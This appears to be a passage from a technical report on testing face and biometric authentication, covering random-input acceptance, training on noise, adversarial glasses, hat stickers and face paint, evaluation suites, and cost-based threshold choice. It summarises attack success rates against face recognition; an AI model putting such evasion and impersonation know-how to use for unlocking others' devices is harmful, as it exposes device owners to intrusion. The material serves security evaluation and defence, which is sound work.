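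The researchers scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. With two features, all the possible inputs then fill a square, and with n features they fill an n-dimensional cube whose volume is 1. The acceptance region A is some part of this cube, and its volume equals the chance that the system accepts an input x chosen uniformly at random:

volume of A = Pr(the system accepts x).

The region's boundary is usually too complicated to calculate, so Zhao and colleagues generated one million random lists of features, submitted them to each user's classifier, and counted how many it accepted. They averaged the results over 50 repetitions. A million samples are enough to measure a volume of 0.78 to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

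They did this for four kinds of biometric data: the movements of 30 people carrying sensors, the touchscreen swipes of 35, photographs of 100 and voice recordings of 118. For each kind, they tried a linear support vector machine (SVM), a radial SVM, a random forest of 100 decision trees and a neural network. A linear SVM separates the user's samples from other people's with a flat boundary, and a radial SVM uses a curved one. A random forest takes a vote among its trees. The table shows the share of random inputs that each system accepted, with its equal error rate in brackets.

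| Data | Linear SVM | Radial SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | 24% (16%) | 18% (14%) | 3% (9%) | 20% (21.5%) |
| Swipes | 49% (32.5%) | 41% (26.5%) | 23% (21%) | 30% (32.5%) |
| Face | 15% (5%) | 1% (4%) | 78% (3%) | 10% (9.5%) |
| Voice | 8% (3%) | 0% (2%) | 1% (4%) | 8% (11.5%) |

Nine of the sixteen systems accepted random inputs more often than they accepted other people's real inputs. The most extreme case was the face system with a random forest, which wrongly accepted 3% of other people's faces but 78% of random inputs. An attacker who could submit random inputs would need fewer than two tries on average to get into this system, and would need to know only how many features it uses and what range of values they can take.

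Acceptance rates vary widely between users, which the averages don't show. The voice system with a random forest accepted only 1% of random inputs overall, but it accepted nearly all of them for one user, and about 50% and 30% for two others. Those three users account for roughly the whole average. A developer who measures the acceptance region should therefore report the highest rates for individual users as well as the mean.

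Raising the threshold did not reliably reduce the share of random inputs accepted. It did for random forests, probably because their trees disagree about inputs unlike any in the training data, which lowers the share of votes to accept. For both kinds of SVM and some of the neural networks, the share of random inputs accepted hardly changed. An owner who raised the threshold on such a system could make it reject many more legitimate users and still leave it open to random inputs.

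### Why a classifier accepts empty space

The user's own samples occupy almost none of the cube. If they covered two-thirds of the range of each of the 512 features in a face embedding, the box around them would have a volume of (2/3)⁵¹², or less than 10⁻⁹⁰. Zhao and colleagues measured an even smaller average volume, about 6 × 10⁻⁹⁸. The box around other people's samples was larger, but its volume was still only about 10⁻⁵⁵. Practically every random input therefore falls where the classifier has seen no examples from anybody.

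Training doesn't penalize a classifier for accepting inputs in this empty space, because its score depends only on the training examples. For example, the researchers divided the range of one face-embedding feature into 100 equal intervals. The user's samples fell in 35 of them and other people's fell in 50, with some overlap, and 24 contained no samples. A classifier can assign those 24 intervals to the user or to other people without making any more training errors. With 512 features, nearly every random input will fall in an empty interval on at least some features.

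Data from additional ordinary users occupies very little of this space. When the researchers increased the number of users in a simulated system from 25 to 150, the acceptance region shrank only slightly.

### When one user's samples vary more

One of Zhao's experiments shows what can happen when one user looks different from day to day. The researchers simulated 50 users with 50 features each. For each feature, a user's samples followed a bell curve around that user's average. The standard deviation was 0.2 for 49 of the users. For the remaining user, the researchers increased it in steps from 0.05 to 0.35.

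As that user's samples became more varied, their false match and false non-match rates rose only slightly, but their acceptance region grew until it filled nearly the whole cube. The system would then accept almost any random input as this user. This happened with all four types of classifier. The averages for all 50 users barely changed, so a tester who looked only at those would have missed the problem.

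The researchers then kept this user's variation at 0.2 and changed everybody else's. When the others varied less than the user, the user's acceptance region was large even though ordinary errors were very rare. As the others' samples varied more, the region shrank. This makes sense because a classifier can separate a widely scattered user from a tight cluster of strangers by rejecting the cluster and accepting everything else. If the strangers are widely scattered too, it has to draw the boundary closer to the user.

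A phone could create the same imbalance if it trained a classifier on its user in 20 headbands and on strangers who were all bareheaded. The classifier might then accept almost anything with a headband. The obvious precaution is to include many strangers in headbands as examples to reject, so that both groups vary in the same way.

The simulation probably overstates how much headbands would matter. The user's samples varied more in all 50 features, but a headband might affect only some of the numbers in an embedding, particularly if the developer has trained the network to ignore headbands.

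### Training on noise

If the problem is that the training data leaves part of the space empty, the developer can add examples there. Zhao and colleagues generated artificial lists of features and labelled them as "not the user". In the new training data, a third of the examples came from the user, a third came from other people, and a third were these artificial lists.

They chose the noise to lie mostly away from the user's own values. If μ is the user's average for a feature and is below 0.5, the noise for that feature comes from a beta distribution, a family of curves for values between 0 and 1, with parameters

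α = |0.5 − μ| + 0.5 and β = 0.5.

This favors values near 1, at the opposite end of the range from the user's. When the average was 0.5 or more, the researchers used the mirror image, which favors values near 0. The next table shows how the noise affected the four face systems.

| Classifier | Equal error rate: before | Equal error rate: after | Random inputs accepted: before | Random inputs accepted: after |
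|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 5% | 6.5% | 15% | 11% |
| Radial SVM | 4% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Random forest | 3% | 3% | 78% | 0% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 6.5% | 10% | 4% |

The random forest stopped accepting random inputs, and its ordinary errors did not increase. The neural network accepted fewer random inputs and made fewer ordinary errors. Ordinary errors stayed the same or fell in thirteen of the sixteen systems. The largest increase was in the neural network for swipes, from 32.5% to 37.5%.

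The remedy did not always work. According to the paper's text, every system now accepted random inputs less often than inputs from ordinary strangers, but its results table shows two exceptions, the linear SVMs for faces and voices. A flat boundary can't wrap closely around the user's samples, which may be why noise helped these systems least. The noise also failed to protect two of the unusually vulnerable users of the random forest for voices.

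Training on artificial noise did little against an attacker who submits random images instead of random features. The researchers made 100,000 images of randomly colored pixels and ran them through the face network. The linear SVM accepted 12% of them before training on the noise and 14% after. The embeddings of these images all lay in a tiny part of the cube, where the artificial noise almost never fell. Adding embeddings of random images to the training data cut the share accepted to 3% or less for every classifier. Training on each kind of noise mainly helped the classifiers reject inputs of the same kind.

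### What the volume leaves out

The 78% figure applies only to an attacker who can bypass both the camera and the network that produces the embeddings. The volume includes every point in the cube with equal weight, even the vast number that no picture could produce. The same face system accepted only about 2% of the random images. On a real phone, most of those images would probably fail even earlier, because the software would find no face in them.

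The size of the acceptance region also depends on how the system makes its decision. On simulated data, Zhao and colleagues tested a matcher that has no trained classifier and measures the cosine similarity between a new input and the user's template. Its acceptance region was close to zero without added noise, but it made more ordinary errors than the classifiers.

The accepted region is small partly because a cosine matcher accepts only embeddings that point in nearly the same direction as the template, and in many dimensions almost all directions are close to right angles with it. For embeddings of 512 numbers that can be positive or negative, a random direction typically scores within about 0.04 of zero. A threshold of 0.50 is more than eleven times that far from zero, so a random embedding has practically no chance of reaching it.

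The region of inputs that a system accepts can have a tiny volume and still contain inputs that are easy to find. It contains the user's own face, and it might also contain a stranger's face below a carefully designed headband. In the invented headband example, the stranger scored 0.50 with a cosine matcher just by wearing the same headband as the user.

A developer could adapt the sampling method by drawing thousands of random patterns on the headbands in strangers' pictures and counting how many the phone accepts. This would restrict the test to things an attacker could print and wear, and the rule of three would give an upper limit on the share of random patterns that work. The test would catch a phone that accepts almost anyone in a busy headband, but it would be much less likely to find the best pattern. In the linear system described earlier, a random pattern typically moved the score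 by 0.01 and an optimised one by 0.20, so testers have to search for optimised patterns directly.

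## Testing what a deliberate attacker gains

Searching for the pattern that best fools one phone shows how well that phone resists attack. To find out whether training on headbands made the phone easier or harder to fool, the tester needs to compare it with a second model trained the same way but without headbands.

### A paired experiment

The developer trains two copies of one network design on the same people, with the same number of pictures and the same amount of training. The first copy is trained only on pictures of people with bare heads. For the second, the developer replaces some of those pictures with pictures of the same people in ordinary headbands. Adding the headband pictures without removing others would give the second copy more training data, which might by itself change its security.

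The tester then attacks both models under the same limits, taken from the developer's list of attackers. If an attacker on that list gets five tries, the attack succeeds when any one of the five unlocks the phone, so the tester counts results by pair of attacker and user rather than by photograph.

Because each model needs its own threshold, the tester can give the two models the same false match rate or the same false non-match rate, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Here are some invented results:

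| Model | Bareheaded strangers accepted | Users in headbands rejected | Attackers in designed headbands accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without headbands, strict threshold | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 10% |
| Trained without headbands, lower threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 30% |
| Trained with headbands | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 16% |

When the false match rate is held at 1 in 10,000, headband training raises the attackers' success from 10% to 16%. This increase shows how much the training reduces security if the owner stays equally strict with ordinary strangers. When the false non-match rate is held at 5% instead, the training lowers the attackers' success from 30% to 16%. This second comparison is between two ways of accepting the same users, retraining the model and lowering the threshold.

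The relevant comparison is at equal false match rates if the system's owner would otherwise leave headband wearers to type a passcode, and at equal false non-match rates if the owner would otherwise lower the threshold.

### Giving each model its own attack

If the tester designs headbands to fool the model trained without them and then tries those headbands on both models, the headband-trained model will probably look safer just because nobody designed the patterns for it. Attacks refined in repeated steps tend to fit the network they were designed on and transfer poorly to others, as *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) notes.

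Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *FACESEC* how misleading it can be to test a network only with attacks designed on other networks. They drew glasses with optimised patterns on pictures of faces so that networks would fail to recognise the faces. Glasses designed on other networks fooled VGGFace 23% of the time and ArcFace101 only 3% of the time, which made ArcFace101 look far more secure. Glasses designed with full knowledge of each network fooled VGGFace 99% of the time and ArcFace101 98% of the time.

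The tester should repeat the search for each model, using the same method and the same computing effort. If doubling the effort makes the attack noticeably more successful, the original search was too weak. If the attack works nearly every time against every model, the tester can't tell which model is weaker. The tester can then shrink the headband or restrict its colors until it starts to fail, and report the success rate at each setting.

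Comparing one model of each kind is also not enough, because two networks trained on identical data still differ. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order. Suppose three training runs without headbands give attack success rates of 8%, 12% and 16%, and three runs with headbands give 10%, 15% and 20%. The average rises from 12% to 15%, but a tester who picked one model of each kind at random would have a one in three chance of finding the headband-trained model safer. If the developer trains five pairs and headbands make no difference, the headband-trained model will be easier to attack in every pair only one time in 32.

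### Plain, random and optimised headbands

Headband training could help an attacker in two ways. The model might become more likely to accept a stranger in any headband, or it might become easier to fool with particular patterns. A test can separate these effects by having strangers try to get in bareheaded, in ordinary headbands, in randomly patterned ones and in optimized ones. The random patterns should match the optimized ones in size, color and contrast, so that only the arrangement differs. The next table shows two invented outcomes for a headband-trained model.

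| What the stranger wears | Accepted, if the model is lenient toward headbands | Accepted, if only designed patterns work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Ordinary headband | 3% | 0.01% |
| Random pattern | 4% | 0.02% |
| Optimised pattern | 16% | 16% |

A test that used only optimised headbands would give 16% in both cases. In the lenient case, however, 3% of strangers get in with a shop-bought headband, which takes no skill. The tester should also run the same four groups against the model trained without headbands, because it may already have been lenient.

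Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, used a control of this kind with face paint. They photographed 20 people with no paint, with a random pattern and with each of two optimised patterns, in five poses and at two distances, taking 1,120 pictures in total. They set the thresholds of ten networks using the unpainted pictures and measured how often each network matched pictures of the same person. The aim was evasion, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

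| Paint | Average of ten networks | FaceNet, the weakest | TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 94.9% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
| Most effective optimised pattern | 80.2% | 48.7% | 90.7% |

On average, the optimised paint lowered accuracy by 19.3 points, while random paint lowered it by 4.6. Without the random pattern for comparison, the whole drop would have seemed to come from the design. Several participants also said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing an optimised pattern.

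### Printed glasses and a sticker on a hat

In the best-known test of a worn object, *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames, and three of the researchers wore them. The face-recognition networks had learned to recognize either 10 or 143 people, including the wearers, and the researchers had full access to the networks. The team photographed each wearer 30 to 50 times per session, indoors, at a fixed distance and without daylight.

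The frames let every wearer evade recognition by every network in at least 80% of pictures. For impersonation, each wearer tried to pass as one randomly chosen person per network, which made six pairings. In four of them, the network ranked the target as the likeliest person in 88% to 100% of pictures, and in the other two it did so in only 16%. When the researchers also required the network's confidence to reach a threshold, as a real system would, the four high rates became 48%, 75%, 100% and 100%, and the two low ones fell to zero.

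The threshold for the larger network still accepted 0.4% of ordinary strangers, 40 times NIST's limit. A threshold strict enough to reject every stranger would have cut the acceptance of legitimate users from 92% to 41%. Modern networks separate people much better, so the impersonation rates are a poor guide to how easily an attacker could fool a current phone.

One unexpected result bears on headband training. One of the three wearers was the only person in the 10-person training set who wore glasses, and this person could evade recognition only with frames larger than the standard ones. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with this wearer. The same person was the target of an impersonation that succeeded at a rate of 88%, so the glasses themselves may have helped the impersonator. A picture of the impersonator in plain frames would have tested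 this, but the researchers compared the patterned frames only with bare faces.

*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) included the comparison missing from the glasses study. Ten people, aged 5 to 36, were photographed first in a plain hat and then with a printed sticker, designed for each person, on the front of the hat. The network was a public version of ArcFace, one of the best available at the time. In most cases the sticker lowered the person's similarity to their own bareheaded picture by more than 0.5, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Because the plain hat was the baseline, this drop measures the effect of the sticker and not of the hat.

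The researchers gave no success rate because that depends on the threshold, which they said could range from about 0.33 to 0.82 for this network. Nine of the ten people scored no more than 0.2 with the sticker, so a system would have failed to recognize them at any threshold in that range. Four of the ten also posed with their heads tilted or turned and in different lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well as the head leaned back. They had a smaller effect on other networks.

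AdvHat shows that a pattern on the forehead can stop a system from recognizing the wearer, but not that it can make a stranger look like the user. In the linear system described earlier, a headband could raise a score exactly as much as it could lower it, but in real networks raising the score seems to be harder. In Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues' *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, teams submitted networks that the organizers attacked with digitally altered pictures. Against the three most accurate entries, evasion succeeded about twice as often as impersonation by the same method.

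### Leaving out the parts that can carry a pattern

A system could defend against worn patterns by ignoring the parts of the face where people wear them. In *Robust face recognition*, Bunzel (2022) identifies the forehead, the eye area, and the nose and mouth as areas where an attacker could wear a pattern inconspicuously. Bunzel examines how much of a face a system needs and whether removing these areas is a workable defense.

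Ignoring one area of the face looks feasible. In a study described in Technology Networks' *Half a Face is Enough for Recognition Software*, a network recognized people from the bottom half of the face 60% of the time and from only the eyes and nose 40% of the time. After the researchers also trained it on partial faces, it reached about 90%, even when the eyes and nose were hidden. But recognition from a single part, such as a cheek or a forehead, was poor both before and after this training. A system that ignored all three of Bunzel's areas would have little left except the cheeks and chin, and probably could not tell enough people apart.

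The study did not test attacks, and even 90% would be a poor result for a phone. Ignoring only the forehead would reduce accuracy less, and would protect against patterned headbands as long as the software removed those pixels before the image reached the network. But the attacker could then switch to patterned glasses, and the network would rely more heavily on the area around the glasses.

### FaceSec and RobFace as evaluation methods

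A developer doesn't have to design every test from scratch. FaceSec, the method behind the comparison of VGGFace and ArcFace101, varies four properties of an attack:

- what changes in the picture: faint noise everywhere, glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, or a face mask with a coarse color pattern;
- whether the attacker knows the network's design, its training data, both or neither;
- whether the goal is evasion or impersonation;
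- whether each face gets its own pattern or up to 20 faces share one.

The method gives an attack success rate for each combination, which can show what information is worth keeping secret. For example, stickers designed to evade a version of FaceNet worked 1% of the time when the attacker knew only the training data and 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the network's design. The rates can also show when one pattern would work for many people. A mask pattern shared by 20 faces still evaded recognition 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the network.

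Tong and colleagues used FaceSec to test a defense that trains networks on faces partly covered by misleading rectangles. The defense protected VGGFace fairly well against glasses and stickers but left it very vulnerable to masks. In FaceNet, it cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. A developer who trained on patterned headbands and tested only headbands could therefore miss a serious weakness to glasses.

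Every attack in FaceSec is digital, including the ones that imitate worn objects, and each success rate comes from about 100 test pictures. The main results also include no comparison with plain masks and do not show how much the rates vary between training runs.

RobFace takes a quicker approach. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, prepared a fixed collection of altered face pictures that tend to fool many networks. The changes include faint noise, patches, glasses, masks, lens distortion, and differences in pose, lighting and age. The system under test says whether each altered picture shows the same person as an unaltered one. Its score for each kind of change is the share of pairs it gets right:

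score = 1 − (wrong answers ÷ altered pairs).

The tester doesn't need access to the network's internals or a new search for each system. Zhang and Sun report that the scores agree well with those from slower methods and take less than a two-hundredth of the time to compute. That makes the suite useful for checking each new version of a product. The tester can also vary the selection with a secret random number to stop developers from tuning a system to the known pictures.

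RobFace is fast because it reuses stored attacks, which a paired experiment has to avoid. Headband training might change a network enough that the stored pictures stop working, while newly designed ones would still succeed. The score also counts wrongly accepted strangers and wrongly rejected users together, so a phone developer would have to separate the two. A good RobFace score is therefore weaker evidence of security than the failure of an attack designed for the system itself.

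### Results that look too good or too bad

Weak and transferred attacks make a system look safer than it is. In the 2025 challenge, the organizers designed the optimized attacks on a public version of ArcFace, which was not among the networks under test. The winning entry blurred each picture slightly before comparing it, and one of the impersonation attacks succeeded against it only 6% of the time. But nobody had designed that attack to survive blurring, so the result is weak evidence of how well the entry would resist an attacker who knows how it works.

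Against the winner, the two optimised evasion attacks succeeded 14% and 41% of the time, while drawing a grid of black lines over the face succeeded 71% of the time. The grid was much more visible than the optimised changes, so these rates are not directly comparable. Still, when an optimised headband does no better than a random one of the same size, the tester should suspect that the search for an attack was weak before concluding that the system is robust.

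A high success rate may come from a system's ordinary recognition errors rather than the attack. Impersonation succeeded about 47% of the time against one adversarially trained entry in the challenge. That entry also had an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered pictures, so much of the 47% was probably ordinary confusion between people. Comparing models at the same false match rate avoids attributing this confusion to the attack.

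Digital tests tend to make attacks look stronger than they are in front of a camera. When Sharif and colleagues altered whole faces digitally, every attack worked, with an average change of 1.7 units per pixel. Printing and scanning such a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 units, more than enough to obscure the change. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used an image generator to simulate their patterns on real faces. The most effective pattern cut average accuracy to 26% in the simulated pictures, compared with 80% with real paint. One large network's accuracy was 12% in the simulation and 95% with real paint. The simulation was better at ranking the patterns than at predicting how well they would work.

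Digital tests are still useful for screening. Tong and colleagues point out that an attacker working with real objects faces more restrictions than one who edits pictures. If a thorough digital search finds no headband that works, a printed one is unlikely to work either. If the search finds one, the tester has to print it and put it on people.

Many tests also skip face detection and send pictures straight to the matching network, although large glasses can make detection fail. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, drew plain oversized frames on pictures of five people. The average probability that the first stage of a face detector assigned to a face fell from 0.83 to 0.51. With a pattern designed to fool the detector and the matcher together, it rose to 0.89. A tester who optimises a headband only against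 the matcher may therefore report attacks that would fail on a phone, or miss a stronger attack that accounts for the whole system.

Attack detectors, often called liveness checks, are another obstacle for the attacker. A 2026 survey, *Face De-Identification*, reports that these checks limit the effectiveness of flat worn accessories, which also work less well against commercial systems. But the survey also describes physical tests in which three-dimensional objects worn on the face got past four commercial anti-spoofing services, two mobile systems and two access-control systems. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites evidence that current face recognition systems are highly vulnerable to attacks using T-shirts.

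Adding a liveness check to the test may not be enough. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) tested five matching networks and three liveness detectors against an attack that uses a reflection to lay one face over another. They used faces on a laptop screen instead of live volunteers, and they argue that using real people would not have changed their conclusions. But the detectors accepted at least 93% of the unattacked laptop pictures as genuine, although a liveness detector should reject a face on a screen. The test also used no depth-sensing hardware, and its thresholds allowed false match rates of 1% or 5%, at least 100 times NIST's limit. A phone with a depth sensor and a strict threshold might give very different results.

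### How close published work comes to the full experiment

None of these studies trained otherwise identical networks with and without headwear in the training data, then attacked each with headwear designed to fool it. Komkov and Petiushko used real hats, but studied evasion on existing networks. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared no pattern, random patterns and optimised ones, but they used paint, and their networks differed in both design and training data. Tong and colleagues retrained several networks and attacked them again, but they trained the networks to resist misleading patches rather than to accept ordinary clothing, and nobody physically wore the attack objects.

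A full experiment on headwear may exist elsewhere. If not, the closest evidence on training for tolerance is Kamath's work with rotated pictures, which involved no faces or worn objects. That evidence gives a developer a reason to run the headband experiment but isn't enough to predict the result.

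## Setting the balance by comparing costs

Suppose the developer has run the headband experiment and now has two models, one that rejects more users and one that accepts more attackers. To choose between them, the developer has to measure both kinds of error in the same unit, and money is the most convenient.

### The expected loss

Over a year, a face unlock system rejects some legitimate users, accepts some ordinary strangers and accepts some attackers. Each of these causes a loss equal to a count times an error rate times a cost. The expected loss is their sum:

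L = U·n·r + S·m·w + A·a·w

- U is the number of attempts by legitimate users, n the false non-match rate and r the cost of one rejection.
- S is the number of ordinary strangers who try the phone and m the false match rate.
- A is the number of deliberate attacks and a the attack success rate. One attack includes all the tries an attacker gets before the phone demands a passcode.
- w is the cost of one wrongful entry.

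The figures in this example are invented. Users make 1,000,000 attempts a year across all the phones, and 1,000 ordinary strangers try to get in. Rejecting a user costs $0.10, or roughly ten seconds of the user's time at $36 an hour. Letting a stranger in costs $2,000.

| | Strict model | Tolerant model |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate | 5% | 2% |
| False match rate | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Attack success rate | 2% | 6% |
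| Yearly cost of rejections | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly cost of ordinary strangers | $20 | $40 |
| Cost of each attack attempted | $40 | $120 |

Without attacks, the tolerant model costs $2,980 a year less than the strict one, but each attack costs $80 more with the tolerant model. The two models therefore cost the same at about 37 attacks a year (2,980 ÷ 80). At 10 attacks a year, the tolerant model costs $3,240 and the strict one $5,420. At 100, they cost $14,040 and $9,020 respectively.

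### Which figures matter most

The developer will be unsure of most of these inputs, so it helps to change them one at a time and see how far the break-even point moves.

| Change to the example | Attacks a year at which the models cost the same |
|---|---|
| None | 37 |
| Twice as many ordinary strangers | 37 |
| A rejection costs $0.20 | 75 |
| A rejection costs $0.01 | 3.5 |
| A wrongful entry costs $20,000 | 3.5 |
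| The tolerant model accepts 3% of attacks | 149 |
| The tolerant model accepts 10% of attacks | 19 |

The number of ordinary strangers and the false match rate hardly matter. Product descriptions tend to give the false match rate, but doubling it adds only $20 to the yearly loss. The difference between the two attack success rates matters far more, and it is also the hardest to measure. Suppose the developer got the rates of 2% and 6% by testing each model against 100 attackers. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from −1 to 9 percentage points. If the difference is 9 points, the tolerant model is better only below about 16 attacks a year, but if it is −1, that model is better however many attacks there are. Testing more attackers would be a better use of money than refining the false match rate.

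If a wrongful entry costs more than $300,000, the strict model is cheaper even if nobody ever attacks, because the extra ordinary strangers accepted by the tolerant model cost more than it saves through fewer rejections. A wrongful entry might cost that much at a control room door, but hardly on a typical phone.

### Attackers respond to the choice

The calculation so far treats the number of attacks as fixed. But people attack more often when they expect to succeed, so a more tolerant model may attract attackers whom the strict one deterred. Economists study such situations as *leader-follower games*, or Stackelberg games. The phone's developer is the leader and chooses first. The attackers are the followers, who see that choice and do whatever suits them best.

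Suppose getting into a phone is worth $1,500 to an attacker. An attempt is then worth $30 on average against the strict model and $90 against the tolerant one. Ten possible attackers already have the equipment and could attack for $20 each. Another 60 would have to spend $50 each. Only the first ten attack the strict model, but all 70 attack the tolerant one.

A developer using the strict model sees ten attacks a year, well below the break-even point of 37, and expects to save $2,180 by switching. That estimate is correct for ten attacks, but the switch itself increases the number to 70, and the yearly loss rises from $5,420 to $10,440.

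To avoid this mistake, the developer should predict the number of attacks separately for each model before comparing losses. The comparison can then favor a compromise. Suppose a third model rejects 4% of users, accepts 3% of attacks and has the strict model's false match rate. An attempt against it is worth $45, which is still too little to attract the 60 attackers who would have to spend $50. This model costs $4,620 a year, less than either of the others. In such a game, the best model is often one with an attack success rate just below the level that would bring in the next group of attackers.

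The game assumes that attackers know their chances and care only about money. In practice, they may learn of a weakness from a published video months after the phone goes on sale, or never learn of it. They also compare the headband with other methods, such as watching the user type the passcode. If one of those remains easier, a more tolerant face model might not attract any new attackers.

### When nobody can estimate the number of attacks

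A developer launching a new product may have no data on attacks. One option is to assume a maximum number of attacks and choose the model with the smallest loss at that number. In the example, this worst-case rule selects the strict model whenever the maximum is above 37.

That rule is cautious because it ignores what the strict model costs if there are no attacks. A milder version compares the largest possible *regret* for each model, meaning the extra loss from having chosen the wrong one. The strict model's largest regret is $2,980, which occurs if there are no attacks. With an upper limit of 60 attacks, the tolerant model's largest regret is $1,820, so the regret rule favors the tolerant model, while the first rule favors the strict one. The regret rule favors the strict model only when the limit exceeds about 75.

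Both rules need a credible upper limit on the number of attacks. Without one, they lead to choosing whichever model accepts the fewest attacks, and ultimately to turning face unlock off. In the example, making every user type a passcode would cost $100,000 a year. Even the strict model would cost more than that if there were over about 2,375 attacks, assuming, generously, that nobody can steal a passcode. The number of phones lost or stolen each year may be a reasonable limit for attacks that require holding the phone, but there is no such limit for attacks over the internet.

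### Setting one threshold against strangers and spoofs

The same comparison can help an owner set a single model's threshold. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2014), in *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks*, criticize two common ways of doing this. Some researchers calculate one threshold for ordinary strangers and another for spoofs, although a working system can have only one. Others set the threshold using strangers alone and then measure how many spoofs get in.

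Pooling the strangers and the spoofs doesn't solve the problem, because the weight of the spoofs then depends on how many people took part. If a test compares each of 50 people with the other 49 and includes one spoof for every genuine sample, it contains 49 comparisons between strangers for every spoof, so spoofs have a weight of 2%.

Their *Expected Performance and Spoofability* framework makes the weights explicit. The first weight, ω, runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the expected share of spoofs among all illegitimate attempts. It produces a combined acceptance rate:

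combined rate = ω × attack success rate + (1 − ω) × false match rate.

The second weight, β, sets the importance of wrongly accepting someone relative to rejecting a user:

weighted error = β × combined rate + (1 − β) × false non-match rate.

The owner chooses the threshold on one set of data and reports the errors on another, so that the threshold is not tuned to the test data. Because nobody knows ω in advance, the framework plots the errors over the whole range of ω. Chingovska and colleagues expect spoofs to be rarer at supervised airport gates than on portable devices, so owners of these two kinds of system would look at different parts of the plot.

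With 37 attacks and 1,000 ordinary strangers, ω is 37/1,037, or about 0.036. The costs in the example give a β of about 0.95. With these weights, the weighted error is the expected loss divided by about $2.17 million, so both measures rank the models in the same order.

However, the framework chooses the threshold at which the weighted errors from wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are as nearly equal as possible, not the one with the lowest total. Suppose one threshold costs $2,000 in wrongful rejections and $4,500 in wrongful acceptances, while a stricter one costs $5,000 and $4,000. The framework chooses the stricter threshold because its two costs are closer together, although it costs $2,500 more in total. An owner who wants the smallest loss would keep the weights and minimize the sum.

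Chingovska and colleagues' tests of four face recognition systems show why the weights matter. They used videos of 50 people and spoofs consisting of printed photographs of them, or digital photographs and videos of them shown on a screen. With thresholds set on ordinary strangers alone, the systems wrongly accepted at most 1.5% of strangers and rejected at most 2.1% of users, but they accepted between 88.5% and 95% of spoofs. A system called GJet accepted the most spoofs at these thresholds but the fewest once the threshold gave spoofs substantial weight, so a buyer who compared the systems only at their usual thresholds would have rejected the one that was easiest to secure.

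With stricter thresholds as the only defence, the average of the combined rate and the false non-match rate climbed to 25% for some systems as ω rose. Adding three spoof detectors kept this average to 4.1% or less in all four systems, and no more than 6% of spoofs got in even when the threshold was set without considering spoofs. The detectors raised ordinary errors slightly, so a system expected to face almost no spoofs did better without them. The systems dated from 2014, and the detectors were tested only on the kinds of spoof in that one collection, so a designed headband might get past them much more often.

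### Whether to pay for an adversarially robust model

A developer can also spend money on reducing the attack success rate, for example through adversarial training. At a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies should not do so yet. Their simple model assumes that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, while a robust model gets attacked inputs wrong no more often than normal ones. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

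loss of accuracy = ordinary accuracy × share of inputs that are attacks.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worthwhile, a drop of at most 0.95 percentage points. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy by far more. In Kamath's experiments on small photographs, it lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points, which by this formula would be worthwhile only if at least about 14% of inputs were attacks.

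Training costs make robust models even harder to justify. Raff and colleagues report that robust training can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. Suppose it costs an extra $90,000, the model makes a million predictions, and accuracy falls by half a percentage point. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model avoids 4,500 errors overall, so it pays for itself only if an error costs more than $20.

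Their other argument is that attackers usually have easier options. Someone with enough access to a company's systems to copy its model can probably do more damage in other ways. Of the eight supposedly real-world cases they reviewed, most did not need a robust model. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have required fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key. They also point out that the printed hat sticker from *AdvHat* is so obvious that it would draw attention to a person trying to avoid recognition. This objection does not apply to an attacker trying to unlock a stolen phone in private.

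The formula depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. In the phone example, 37 attacks among a million attempts would justify losing less than 0.004 percentage points of accuracy. But a wrongful entry costs 20,000 times as much as a rejection. With those costs included, the developer could accept a loss of about 40 points, because the equation also assumes that the ordinary model lets in every attacker. Neither figure is a sensible target, but the gap between them shows that the frequency of attacks is of little use without their cost. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts, and that robust models may then be worthwhile.

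Minimizing the average loss can also be the wrong goal when a single breach would be grave. At a 2% success rate, at least one breach becomes more likely than not after 35 attempts, and at 6% after 12. If the phone belongs to a journalist whose contacts could be imprisoned, the owner may care more about the chance of any breach than about the average yearly loss. Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

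The low cost of repeating an attack also weakens their argument. Designing one may be expensive, but once attackers can inject images into remote identity checks, they can target thousands of accounts at little extra cost. At the example's rates, 5,000 attempts would cost $200,000 with the strict model and $600,000 with the tolerant one. A low number of attacks last year is weak evidence that attacks on this scale won't happen.

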